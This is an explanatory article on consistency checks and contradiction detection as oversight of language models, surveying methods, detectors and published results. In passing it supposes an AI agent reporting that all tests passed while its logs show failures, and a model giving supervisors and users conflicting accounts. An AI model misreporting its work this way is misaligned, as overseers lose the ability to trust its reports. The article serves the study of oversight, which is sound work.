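# Consistency checking and contradiction detection as oversight of language models

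## What is a consistency check, and what can it tell an overseer?

A consistency check tests whether two or more outputs of a language model together satisfy a rule, which may be as simple as "the same question should get the same answer". If the outputs break the rule, at least one of them is wrong, and the person running the check can tell this without knowing the right answer.

Evaluators usually test a model by scoring its outputs against ground truth, the answers known to be correct. For many questions, ground truth isn't available. A forecast about 2035 can't be scored yet, judges disagree about hard legal cases, and a long piece of research may take too long to verify. Consistency checking is one method of scalable oversight, which aims to let a weaker overseer supervise a model whose work the overseer can't fully check.

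Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) give a real case in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*. They asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River lies south of the Salar de Arizaro. The model reasoned that the river is in India, in the northern hemisphere, and the salt flat is in Argentina, in the southern, and answered No. In a separate session (one conversation or run, with no memory of any other), they asked whether the Salar de Arizaro lies south of the Ajay River. The model argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents, and again answered No. Each answer looks plausible alone, but even a reader who had never heard of either place could work out that both cannot be true unless the two places share exactly the same latitude.

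### Consistency relations

The rule behind a check is a consistency relation. It has the form: if the inputs stand in relation R, the outputs must stand in relation S. In the river example, R holds when the second question swaps the two places, and S holds when one answer is Yes and the other No. For a model f and inputs x₁ to xₙ:

R(x₁, …, xₙ) ⟹ S(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ))

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023), which reports experiments on chess, forecasting and legal decisions, adds the condition that S must hold of the true answers whenever R holds of the inputs. This condition is why a failed check shows an error. If every output were correct, S would hold of the outputs, so if S fails, at least one output is wrong.

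Four relations come up constantly. The examples are those of Fluri and colleagues.

| Relation | Inputs (R) | Outputs (S) | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | The same question in different words | The same answer | Two wordings of "Will Cavendish bananas fall below half of world banana exports by 2035?" |
| Negation | A statement and its denial | Opposite verdicts, or probabilities that add up to 1 | Women will, or will not, make up over half of the US Senate in 2035 |
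| Entailment | One event cannot happen without the other | The second event is at least as probable as the first | Argentina wins the 2026 World Cup; Argentina survives the group stage |
| Monotonicity | The same quantity at successive dates | Values that move in one direction only | The men's 100-metre world record cannot get slower |

There is no fixed list of consistency checks. *Consistency in Language Models*, a survey by Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025), also describes symmetry and transitivity. Symmetry means that the answer stays the same when two texts are swapped. Transitivity means that a model that accepts "X implies Y" and "Y implies Z" also accepts "X implies Z".

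A small mistake in writing a relation can make it invalid. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose that if two statements contradict each other, the model's verdicts on them should contradict each other too. This rule works in their example, which starts from a statement the model has already learned as true. It fails for an arbitrary pair, where the safe rule is only that the model should not call both statements true. For example, "The treaty dates from 1920" contradicts "the treaty dates from 1921", yet a model that calls both false may be right, because the treaty may date from 1919.

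### Within a session, across sessions and across artifacts

Within a single session, a model's earlier answers are part of the input for its next one. A contradiction between answers still proves that at least one is wrong, but agreement is only weak evidence that they are correct, because the model may just be following what it already wrote.

Separate sessions remove that possibility, because the model cannot see its first answer when it gives the second. But language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same question put twice may get two answers, and a single contradiction may be due to chance. One of the two answers is wrong either way, but an overseer who wants to know whether the model has a persistent fault needs to repeat the questions. Arcuschin and colleagues put each question to a model ten times. They counted a pair of questions as a failure only if accuracy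 differed by at least 50 percentage points between the two versions, the model favoured Yes or No across the whole group of similar questions, and the version it answered less accurately was the one whose correct answer was the opposite of the favoured one. Of 4,834 pairs, GPT-4o-mini failed 13.49% by this measure, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a short limit on its reasoning, failed two, or 0.04%. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the measure requires known answers, which an overseer would lack in practice.

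The third place to look is across artifacts, which are things a model produces that someone can compare later, such as reports, logs, code or documents. Suppose a model working as a programmer reports that all tests passed, while the log of the same job records two failures. The logic is the same as with the river questions, but if ordinary software wrote the log, the overseer has good reason to doubt the report. However, two documents written months apart may disagree because the facts changed in between, so the relation has to fix the date as well as the subject.

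### The asymmetry between contradiction and agreement

A contradiction proves that at least one answer is wrong, but not which one, or whether the other is right. For the two river questions, exactly one of the two "No" answers is wrong, because one place must be south of the other. If a model gives someone's birth year as 1871 in one session and 1874 in another, both may be wrong.

Agreement does not prove that answers are correct. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*, illustrates this with two experts who take the same test when nobody has the answer key. If they disagree anywhere, they cannot both have full marks. If they agree everywhere, any score is possible, including both getting every question wrong. He also counts the possibilities that logic can exclude for a single expert who sorts ten items into two classes, labeling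 four "a" and six "b". Before anyone sees the responses, there are 286 possible combinations of answer key and score. Only 35 fit the four-and-six split, but they still include ten right out of ten and none right out of ten.

Passing some checks does not prove that a model is consistent. Fluri and colleagues point out that one counterexample is enough to show that a model is inconsistent, but proving that it is consistent over all possible inputs is computationally infeasible for most properties. A model that passes every check in a test suite may therefore still contradict itself on other inputs. Even a model that never contradicts itself may be wrong, since it can give the same wrong answer every time, and asking again would not reveal the error.

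*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) applies this asymmetry to language models that grade the work of other models. In a simple version of its alarm, two judges mark the same 100 answers as right or wrong, and the overseer requires each judge to be at least 90% accurate. Two judges who meet that standard make at most 20 errors between them. One of them must be wrong each time they disagree, so they can disagree on at most 20 answers. If they disagree on 30, at least one judge is less than 90% accurate. The alarm never goes off when both judges meet the standard, and it needs no answer key. But it also doesn't go off when both judges make the same mistakes, which is a serious gap if they are similar models trained on similar text.

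### A lower bound on errors

The same reasoning turns a count of contradictions into a minimum number of errors. If 1,000 answers are split into 500 pairs that share no answers, and 60 of those pairs contain a contradiction, then at least 60 answers are wrong, or 6% of the total, because each contradictory pair holds at least one wrong answer. The violation rate, meaning the share of checks that the model fails, is 60 out of 500, or 12%. The minimum error rate is half of that because each check covers two answers.

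The test puts almost no upper limit on the number of wrong answers. Both answers may be wrong in the 440 pairs that agree and in the 60 that don't, so all 1,000 could be false. For yes-or-no questions and their reversals, the maximum drops to 940, because one answer in each contradictory pair has to be right.

The simple count works only if no answer appears in more than one pair. One wrong answer compared with 60 right ones produces 60 contradictions but only one error. When pairs overlap, the minimum number of errors is the smallest number of answers whose removal would eliminate every contradiction. Repeating a question can raise this minimum. If ten sessions answer a question that has one right answer, and the most common reply appears four times, at least six replies are wrong.

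How close the minimum comes to the true number of errors depends on the kind of mistake the model makes. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered No 198 times out of 200 to the first river question and 126 times out of 200 to the second. However the answers to the two questions are paired, at least 124 pairs consist of two Nos (198 + 126 − 200). Two Nos contradict each other, so an overseer who knows no geography could state that at least 124 of the 400 answers are wrong. According to the map, 126 are wrong, or at most 128. The minimum is this close because nearly all the errors were on one of the two questions. If the model had placed the Ajay River in Patagonia and reasoned correctly from there, it would have answered Yes to the first question and No to the second every time. All 400 answers would have been wrong, and the check would have found no contradictions.

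### Metamorphic testing

Software engineers used consistency checks long before language models existed. Testing a program requires some way to decide whether its output is correct, called an oracle, and many programs have no practical one. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) proposed deriving new tests from the results of old ones. One of its examples is a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network. In a large network, it is hard for a person to confirm that a path is the shortest. But if the network has no one-way links, the distance from x to y should equal the distance from y to x, so the tester can run the program in both directions and compare the results. The tester can also choose a point along the path, use the program to find the distance of each leg, and check that the two distances add up to the total.

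Chen and colleagues also cite Manuel Blum's earlier work on programs that check other programs. That work has the same asymmetry, because any output the checker rejects is wrong, but an output it accepts may be wrong too.

*Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 93 studies that combine metamorphic testing with language models. In metamorphic testing, the tester transforms source inputs into follow-up inputs, runs the system on all of them and checks whether the outputs satisfy a specified relation. The technique is attractive because a tester can write a relation once and then apply it to millions of generated inputs without labelling any of them, as *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) explains. Fluri and colleagues class their own checks as metamorphic testing, but apply them to questions whose answers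 are beyond human knowledge, not just difficult to obtain.

A contradiction proves an error only if the relation really holds for those inputs and the tester has read the outputs correctly, which is harder to ensure with ordinary language than with a network of paths. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, collected 191 relations from earlier research, implemented 36 of them and ran 561,297 groups of related inputs through three language models. Terragni gives the average failure rate as 18%, with up to 80% for individual relations. But when the team examined 937 of the reported violations by hand, about 62% were genuine. False alarms can arise when a paraphrase changes the meaning, when two different answers are both acceptable, or when software compares the outputs incorrectly.

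Even a textbook relation may not hold when the task changes slightly. Zheng and colleagues illustrate the method with a program that labels film reviews as positive, neutral or negative. The label should stay the same when "good" is replaced with "excellent", but on a five-star scale that substitution could correctly change the rating.

If 62% of the 60 contradictions in the earlier example were genuine, about 37 would remain, and the guaranteed minimum error rate of 6% would become an estimate of 3.7%. The 62% comes from particular tasks and models, so it should not be assumed to hold in other settings. An overseer who wants to quote a minimum error rate has to examine a sample of the flagged pairs first.

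### Self-consistency, and other methods of oversight

Much of the research on reasoning uses "self-consistency" to mean choosing an answer by majority vote. The system samples several answers to one question and returns the most common one. If seven of ten samples are 12, the system returns 12 and discards the other three. A consistency check instead treats the disagreement as evidence that at least three of the ten samples are wrong. Pres and colleagues apply "self-consistency" to every relation between a model's outputs, and Novikova and colleagues found definitions in the literature that sometimes contradict each other. Because usage varies, "self-consistency" here means only majority voting.

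Fluri and colleagues contrast consistency checks, which look for answers that are demonstrably wrong, with some better-known methods of scalable oversight, in which people and capable models interact to reach answers that deserve confidence. The two aims can be combined. In debate, two copies of a model argue for opposing answers before a judge, who may know much less than they do but can recognise a contradiction in one side's case. Consistency checks can also be applied to a reward model, which is trained to score outputs so that developers can use the scores to train another model. If it scores two equivalent answers differently, at least one score is wrong. In weak-to-strong training, a stronger model learns from a weaker supervisor's labels, some of which will be wrong. Checking the stronger model's own answers for consistency provides a second source of evidence about which labels to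 distrust.

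## How does software find contradictions in what models write?

Unlike the river questions, most of what an overseer has to check doesn't come in ready-made pairs. A model that works on a project for a week may leave thousands of statements in its reports, logs and messages, and any two could conflict. Software that searches this material usually works in five steps. It extracts the claims, identifies the people, things and dates they refer to, selects pairs worth comparing, classifies each pair, and saves the relevant passages for a human reviewer.

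### From text to candidate pairs

A sentence can hold several claims, so the first step is to split the text into short statements that a reader could check separately. *VISTA* (Lewis, Perrault and colleagues, 2025), which describes a system for checking dialogue, gives the example "I didn't know that embroidery is a needlework technique". This sentence contains one claim about embroidery and another about the speaker. A language model does the splitting, and it works better on a whole turn of the conversation, because splitting sentence by sentence lost claims that the speaker only implied, or that depended on an earlier sentence for the meaning of a word like "it".

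Errors made when splitting text into facts can look like contradictions later. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) present CLAIRE, a system that looks for conflicts between Wikipedia articles, in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*. To build a test set, they had GPT-4o split 10,000 passages into 89,300 facts, and an automatic filter picked out 1,880 that seemed to conflict with something elsewhere. People then compared these facts with their source passages and kept only 955. The error rate among all 89,300 facts is probably much lower, because garbled facts are more likely than accurate ones to conflict with other articles.

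Next, the software has to establish what each claim is about. In one of CLAIRE's examples, François de Bourbon-Montpensier was born in 1492 and received the title of Duke of Châtellerault in 1515, but a table in another article dates the title's creation 23 years earlier. To notice the conflict, the software must recognise that both articles refer to the same title. CLAIRE can pause its search to gather background on people or places with similar names and write a short note on how they differ. It can also prompt a language model to explain an unfamiliar term, such as the tie-break rules in tennis.

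For a short text, the software can compare every claim with every other. For longer ones it uses retrieval, which means running a search for each claim to find others on the same subject. Looking only at neighbouring passages would miss too much. *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied long stories written by language models and found that geographical contradictions appeared on average 31% of the story's length away from the original fact, or about 2,800 words in a 9,000-word story. The paper also found that in two Qwen models, passages with errors had 12% and 19% higher entropy than the text as a whole, meaning that the model was less certain which word should come next. Software with access to the model's word probabilities might therefore be able to use entropy to decide which passages to check first.

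A fact-checker can stop after finding a source that supports a claim, but a search for contradictions has to go on, since another source may refute it. In the definition that Semnani and colleagues use, a fact f is inconsistent with a collection of documents C if some set of documents E within C refutes it:

∃E ⊆ C such that NLI(E, f) = Refutes

E is a set because a conflict may appear only when a reader combines two documents. FEVEROUS, a widely used fact-checking dataset, labels many claims as supported by Wikipedia. Semnani and colleagues found that Wikipedia also contained evidence against 7.3% of those claims.

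The last step is to record the evidence. Li and colleagues' program, ConStory-Checker, stores both quotations, their exact positions, the type of error and an explanation of the conflict, so that a reviewer doesn't have to reread the story. Good evidence can save a lot of time. In one test, eight experienced Wikipedia editors found 64.7% more inconsistencies per hour with CLAIRE than with search engines and chatbots of their choice. The test was small, and the researchers chose articles they knew contained several inconsistencies.

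### Three kinds of classifier

The oldest approach looks for contradictions between pairs of sentences. *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems* (2025) recounts how early systems compared features such as parts of speech and similarity of wording. Natural language inference models are instead trained on labelled examples to classify whether one text entails another, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. "The bridge opened in 1932" contradicts "The bridge opened in 1934" and is neutral towards "The bridge is made of steel". These models are usually small enough to run on large numbers of pairs. However, they are given only the two texts, so their answer will be wrong if "the bridge" refers to two different bridges. Lewis and colleagues cite earlier comparisons in which such models worked well across subjects but often mishandled opinions and conversational context.

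A general-purpose language model can also act as the judge. It can read a whole conversation, follow instructions about what counts as a conflict, and explain its decision. It costs more per comparison, and its accuracy depends heavily on which model is used. Lewis and colleagues gave several models 500 conversations, half of which contained a contradiction. GPT-5 flagged 86.8% of the real contradictions (its recall), and 91.6% of its flags were correct (its precision). Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, had a recall of 94.4% but a precision of only 51.9%, close to the 50% that a program would get by flagging every conversation.

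The most rigorous option is to translate the claims into logic and give them to a constraint solver, a program that checks whether a set of formal statements can all be true together. A solver can find contradictions that comparing claims in pairs would miss. For example, any two of the claims "Ana arrived before Ben", "Ben arrived before Carla" and "Carla arrived before Ana" can be true together, but all three cannot.

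Solvers are very reliable once statements are in formal language, and most mistakes come from translating them. Labruna, Bonetta and Magnini (2026), in *Towards Detecting Inconsistencies in End-to-end Generated TODs*, tested a solver on conversations in which a system helps a user find, for example, a restaurant. In their opening example, the user asks for cheap Spanish food and the system recommends Beirut, a Lebanese restaurant. The solver compares the details in the conversation with a database and with each other, then suggests the smallest set of changes that would remove the conflict, such as replacing Beirut with a Spanish restaurant called Taberna. It classified 91.6% of 108 conversations correctly when the details were already marked in the dataset. Accuracy fell to 75.9% when GPT-4o had to extract the details, and to 79% when the solver checked each turn separately.

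### Why most alarms may be false

Few pairs of claims in a report contradict each other. A report with 1,000 claims contains 1,000 × 999 ÷ 2 = 499,500 pairs. Suppose 500 of them are contradictions, and a detector finds 95% of these but also wrongly flags 1% of the other 499,000 pairs. It will find 475 contradictions and raise about 4,990 false alarms, so only about 9% of the pairs it flags will be real contradictions.

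Retrieval reduces the number of harmless pairs that the detector must check. Suppose it narrows the search to 10,000 pairs, including 450 of the 500 real conflicts. Because these pairs concern the same subjects, real conflicts are harder to tell from harmless pairs, and the share of harmless pairs that the detector flags might rise to 5%. A second pass by a stronger model, given more of the surrounding text, might then keep 90% of the real conflicts and only 10% of the false alarms.

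| Method | Pairs examined | Real conflicts flagged | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare every pair | 499,500 | 475 | 4,990 | 9% |
| Retrieval first | 10,000 | 428 | 478 | 47% |
| Retrieval and a second pass | 10,000, then 906 | 385 | 48 | 89% |

With these illustrative figures, the drawback of better precision is that 115 of the 500 conflicts now go unnoticed. The second pass also helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first, which is likely when both use the same model and text.

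Semnani and colleagues ran CLAIRE on 700 facts chosen at random from Wikipedia. It flagged 44 as contradicting other facts, and people confirmed 23 of those, a precision of 52%. From this they estimate that at least 3.3% of the facts in the English Wikipedia contradict another, with a margin of error of 1.7 percentage points. The true share could be higher because CLAIRE may have missed some contradictions. Their estimates imply that Wikipedia contains about 2.4 billion facts, which form nearly three quintillion pairs, too many to compare them all.

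Test sets often overstate a detector's precision because half of their examples are contradictions. The GPT-5 judge wrongly flagged 8% of the harmless conversations, so its precision would fall from 91.6% to about 10% if only 1% of conversations contained a contradiction. A 1% rate is plausible. Lewis and colleagues had people label 888 claims from four existing dialogue datasets, and only eight were contradicted by the source document or an earlier claim, even though the sample deliberately included 20 conversations in which a model had flagged a contradiction.

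### Long stories and conversations

ConStory-Checker applies the whole pipeline to fiction. Li and colleagues asked a range of models for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. OpenAI's o4-mini then searched each story with separate prompts for plot and timeline, characters, the rules of the story's world, factual details, and narrative style. It extracted passages that might conflict, compared them in pairs and wrote a report on each contradiction.

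To test the checker, the researchers had a Qwen model write 200 stories containing 1,000 deliberate errors. The checker had a recall of 55% and a precision of 88.4%. It did worst on narrative coherence, where it found 35% of the errors. The true precision may be a little higher, because the Qwen model could also have made errors by accident, and the scoring would count any of those the checker caught as false alarms. Two professional web novelists who read the same stories found only 17% of the errors according to the paper's text, or 14% according to its results table. But they read all 200 stories in two days, for a dollar a story, so their results are weak evidence of what a careful editor would find.

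Among the models that wrote stories for the main study, GPT-5 had the lowest rate of detected errors, at 0.113 per 10,000 words, or about one in 88,000 words. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one in about 19,000 words, and MiniMax-M1 had one in about 2,900. If the checker misses natural errors as often as planted ones, the real rates are about 1.6 times as high.

VISTA checks a conversation one turn at a time. It keeps a list of the claims established so far and compares each new claim with that list and a reference document. If neither supports the claim, VISTA labels it as contradicted, lacking evidence, a matter of opinion or personal experience, or an admission of not knowing. The difference between the first two labels is important because an unconfirmed claim does not yet conflict with anything. VISTA adds supported claims and opinions to the list.

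In its standard form, VISTA does not show the judge the conversation when it compares claims. This causes trouble with pairs like "The assistant's brother lives out of town" and "The assistant's brother lives in the city". The assistant could have two brothers, and only the conversation shows that it means one. Lewis and colleagues therefore tried adding the full conversation to the judge's instructions. They also tested a plain judge, which read the conversation without extracting any claims. The scores below are F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100.

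| Model | VISTA, claims only | VISTA with the conversation | Plain judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 24.9 | 86.1 | 89.1 |
| GPT-4o | 72.7 | 82.0 | 74.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 34.6 | 72.7 | 65.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 60.6 | 74.6 | 71.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6 | 42.7 | 67.0 |

Restoring the context raised every score, by between 9.3 and 61.2 points. Most of the improvement came from catching contradictions that the models had previously missed. GPT-5's recall, for example, rose from 15.2% to 86.4%. The plain judge still scored slightly higher with GPT-5. It also scored higher with Llama 3.1 8B, but that means little because Llama flagged nearly everything. The list of earlier claims helped weaker models most. Without it, DeepSeek-V3's score fell from 72.7 to 50.0, while GPT-5's fell by only one point. A strong model may therefore not need the list when it can read the whole conversation at once, but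 checking a month of logs would still require a way to choose what the model reads.

### Checking and repairing related answers

A solver can also check a model's answers while the model is still giving them. Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026), in *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, wrote 390 case files, each a set of facts and rules about something like room bookings or access permissions. The model answers a bundle of about five related questions on a file, deciding whether the file proves a statement, disproves it or leaves it open. Each answer commits the model to something. "Proved" commits it to the statement, "disproved" to its negation, and "unknown" to neither. After t answers, the model's commitments are:

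Bₜ = φ(P) ∧ ψ(q₁, a₁) ∧ … ∧ ψ(qₜ, aₜ)

Here φ(P) is the case file in logical form, and ψ(qᵢ, aᵢ) is the commitment that follows from the answer to question i. If the statements in Bₜ cannot all be true together, the answers contradict each other or the file. For example, a model may answer that two meetings can overlap, and later that overlapping meetings never exceed the room's capacity, although the file shows that these two would exceed it.

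When this happens, the solver picks out a group of commitments that cannot all be true, and the program shows them to the model. The model first tries to change or weaken its latest answer, and withdraws earlier ones only if that fails. After two failed attempts, the program changes the latest answer to "unknown".

Across five models, the average share of bundles without a contradiction rose from 52% to 84% with checking alone, and to 91% with repair. Accuracy on individual questions rose from 77% to about 82%. Majority voting over 20 samples per question reached 83% accuracy but left only 59% of bundles free of contradictions, because it settles each question separately. Part of the gain in consistency is built into the method, since the solver enforces the same property that the score measures. The modest gain in accuracy is better evidence that repair improves the answers. All these figures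 need some caution because the paper describes all of its labels as solver-verified in one place but only 50 of the 390 cases in another, and it gives DeepSeek-R1 a starting accuracy of 80% in one table and 68% in the next.

In *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025) asked models to compare pairs of dates or places and drew each answer as an arrow from one item to the other. If the arrows form a loop, the answers contradict each other. The inconsistency score is the smallest share of arrows whose removal would eliminate every loop. Removing them makes the remaining answers consistent, but those answers may still be false. Finding the exact minimum takes too long on large graphs, so the researchers use an approximation that can overstate it. For events in the ancient world, DeepSeek-R1 scored 9.5% and Llama 3 8B scored 25.9%.

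They then reversed the arrows that caused contradictions and used the repaired answers to draw maps of the United States. GPT-4o's map roughly resembled the real one. Qwen2-7B's was close to a random scatter of states, although its answers no longer contained a contradiction.

### Do models notice contradictions without being asked?

All the judges described above had instructions to look for conflicts. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026) tested whether models notice a conflict while doing another task. Each prompt gave a starting fact and a chain of rules: if A then B, if B then C, and so on to F. It also stated that C is false, although the starting fact and the rules imply that it is true. The model had to decide whether F is true, false or indeterminate, and the researchers counted "indeterminate" as correct.

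The test covered 16 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Seven were trained to answer directly, and they almost always said F was true. Six of these never gave the intended answer, and the seventh gave it once in 320 attempts. The other nine, which are reasoning models that write out intermediate steps before answering, scored between 7.5% and 72.5%. Most of the 16 had no trouble with a chain of 128 rules that contained no contradiction. Several did better with the conflicting statement at the end of the prompt, and others with it at the start.

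The prompt never told the models to answer "indeterminate" if the premises conflicted. In classical logic, contradictory premises imply every statement, so answering "true" is not clearly a mistake. Most models had only 40 attempts, and the test included no leading commercial systems. The result does not show that these models cannot detect contradictions, but it suggests that an overseer should explicitly ask them to check for contradictions, because a model summarising documents may build on one without mentioning it.

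### Where test contradictions come from

The easiest way to make a test set is to alter true statements. Semnani and colleagues report that FEVER, FEVEROUS and similar fact-checking datasets typically get their refuted claims this way. The builder then knows where each contradiction is, but the alterations may not resemble the mistakes that people and models make. The unaltered examples can also contain inconsistencies. Before changing anything, Labruna and colleagues found inconsistencies in about 10% of a standard set of conversations that they had assumed to be consistent.

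Natural contradictions are more realistic but harder to collect. The WikiContradict dataset relies on warnings that Wikipedia editors attached to conflicting passages. When Semnani and colleagues examined it, many of its labels were out of date because editors had since fixed the conflicts. Their own dataset, WikiCollide, uses a fixed copy of Wikipedia and has 955 facts, 331 of which conflict with something else in the encyclopedia. More than half of the conflicts are about numbers, and 42% of those are a difference of one, often in a year. The label "consistent" is less certain, because it means only that annotators found no conflict after reading an average of 21 passages.

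| Test set | Source of the contradictions | Share of examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue: RGM-Contradictions, sampled by Lewis and colleagues | Models contradicted their own earlier turns | 50% | F1 of 89.1 for GPT-5 as a plain judge |
| Dialogue: 108 conversations from Labruna and colleagues | Random changes to details | 50% | 75.9% accuracy for GPT-4o with a solver |
| Documents: 200 stories from Li and colleagues | A model planted 1,000 errors | Five errors per story | 55% recall and 88.4% precision for o4-mini |
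| Large corpus: WikiCollide, from Semnani and colleagues | Already present in Wikipedia | 34.7% | AUROC of 75.1% for CLAIRE |

AUROC is the probability that the system gives a randomly chosen inconsistent fact a higher inconsistency score than a randomly chosen consistent one, so guessing would score 50%. The results in the table use different measures, so they cannot be ranked against each other. WikiCollide is also unusually difficult because the automatic filter had already discarded facts that didn't appear to conflict with anything, so even the consistent facts that remained look suspicious. All of these results come from models released in 2024 and 2025.

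### Apparent contradictions

Some pairs of claims look contradictory but can both be true, for example because the facts changed between two documents. Software can often handle such changes by storing the date each claim describes, rather than the date of the document, which may be much later.

Ambiguous words cause a similar problem. Georgia has about 11 million people if the writer means the American state, and under four million if the writer means the country. Ambiguity in technical terms can be harder to spot, because two reports may use the same word, such as "unemployed", with different official definitions. Reviewers also have to decide which differences in definition to excuse. WikiCollide counts some of them, and a reviewer who excused them would find a lower rate of inconsistency.

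Models also adjust what they write to the audience. A summary for managers may give attendance as "about 500" while the full report has 487, and the two agree, allowing for rounding. But if the summary describes a data transfer as smooth and the technical report mentions two corrupted tables, the managers are left with a false belief. One test is whether readers who saw the details would still consider the simpler version accurate. An overseer should not automatically excuse differences between audiences, because consistency checks should catch a model that gives its supervisors and its users conflicting accounts.

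Checkers need to treat corrections separately. Suppose a model reports that a bug is in one part of a program, runs another test, and then reports that the bug is somewhere else. The claims conflict, but the second replaces the first. In the experiments by Salla and colleagues, the case file never changed, so a reversal could only be the repair of a mistake, but in ordinary work new evidence keeps arriving. A checker can mark an earlier claim as withdrawn if the later text acknowledges the change and points to the evidence for it, and still flag unexplained reversals. In fiction, a surprise ending may contradict what the reader was led to believe, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their checker cannot tell a planned surprise from an error.

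CLAIRE's interface helps people with such cases by presenting one argument that the passages conflict and another that they are compatible. The second argument needs checking too, because a capable language model can produce an explanation that reconciles almost any two statements. If the explanation is that the assistant has two brothers, the reviewer should look for a passage that mentions the other brother.

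## What do consistency checks show when nobody knows the right answer?

Fluri and colleagues tried their checks on a chess engine's ratings of positions, forecasts of events years away, and legal decisions. For each task, they wrote rules that a non-expert could apply and counted how often the models broke them.

### A superhuman chess engine

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program that plays chess better than any human. It rates each position from −1 (the player to move will lose) to 1 (that player will win). Nobody can say whether a rating of 0.3 is right, but even a beginner can see that some positions must have equal ratings. Rotating the board changes nothing if there are no pawns and castling is impossible. Swapping White's position with Black's also changes nothing. If a player has only one legal move, making it cannot change the expected result. The rating should also barely change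 after the engine's recommended move.

| Check | Positions tested | Ratings differ by over 0.05 | Ratings differ by over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect the board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.09% |
| Play the recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.01% |
| Swap the two sides | 400,000 | 0.4% | Under 0.01% |

The large failures are rare but serious. In one position from a master-level game, the engine estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to zero because the move let White force checkmate.

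Making the engine stronger by having it search eight times as many positions before giving a rating reduced the number of failures by a factor of between 3 and 6.6, but did not eliminate them. The researchers also chose test positions with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly modifies the positions that produced the worst failures so far. They found up to nine times as many large failures this way as with random positions, but fewer small ones. A violation rate therefore depends on both the model and how the inputs are chosen, and a low rate on random inputs is weak evidence about the worst cases.

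### Forecasts and legal judgments

To test forecasting, the researchers wrote 1,220 versions of 380 questions and gave them to GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. The four checks used negation, paraphrase, monotonicity and Bayes' rule, which requires that P(A given B) × P(B) equals P(B given A) × P(A), since both products are the probability that A and B both happen. The table gives the share of "strong" violations, which scored above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

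| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

GPT-4 did much better on the simple checks but only a little better on Bayes' rule. However, the rows can't be ranked against each other because their scores are calculated differently. The score for Bayes' rule is the square root of the difference between the two products, so a difference of 0.04 counts as a strong violation. For negation, the probabilities have to miss a total of 1 by 0.2. When the researchers asked the identical question four times, random variation accounted for less than 20% of the strong violations.

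When GPT-4 was told to write out the opposite of each question and answer both together, strong negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but paraphrase violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Getting a model to pass one check may therefore not help it pass the others.

The first legal test used a small language model trained to predict whether a case involved a violation of the European Convention on Human Rights. When the researchers reworded a random fact in the case, the verdict changed only if the model had been close to undecided. When they reworded the fact that the model weighted most heavily, half of its "no violation" verdicts flipped.

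In the second test, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, using real criminal records and altered versions of them. For 78 suspects, or 5%, it refused bail on the original record and approved it on a worse one. The low rate is weak evidence of good judgment. Each record contained only a few facts, which a simple rule can handle consistently, and even a model that refused bail to everyone would never fail this check.

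### What coherence guarantees

Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.8 to a claim and 0.5 to its negation. These probabilities are incoherent, meaning they break the rules of probability, because they add up to 1.3 instead of 1. The nearest coherent pair is 0.65 and 0.35. We can compare the two pairs by scoring each probability by its squared distance from what happened, counting 1 for true and 0 for false.

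| Outcome | Total error for 0.8 and 0.5 | Total error for 0.65 and 0.35 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim is true | 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.29 | 0.1225 + 0.1225 = 0.245 | 0.045 |
| The claim is false | 0.64 + 0.25 = 0.89 | 0.4225 + 0.4225 = 0.845 | 0.045 |

The total falls by 0.045 whichever outcome occurs. On a graph with one probability on each axis, the coherent pairs form a straight line, with the two possible outcomes at its ends. By Pythagoras' theorem, moving from a point off the line to the nearest point on it reduces the squared distance to each end by the square of the distance moved, which here is 0.15² + 0.15² = 0.045.

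An overseer can make this improvement without knowing anything about the subject. But the reduction is the same in both rows, so it doesn't indicate which outcome will occur. The guarantee also covers only the total error. If the claim is true, moving the first probability from 0.8 to 0.65 makes that forecast worse, but the other forecast improves by more. The guarantee doesn't mean that coherent forecasters are more accurate than incoherent ones. If the claim is true, an incoherent forecaster who gave it 0.9 and its negation 0.2 has a total error of only 0.05.

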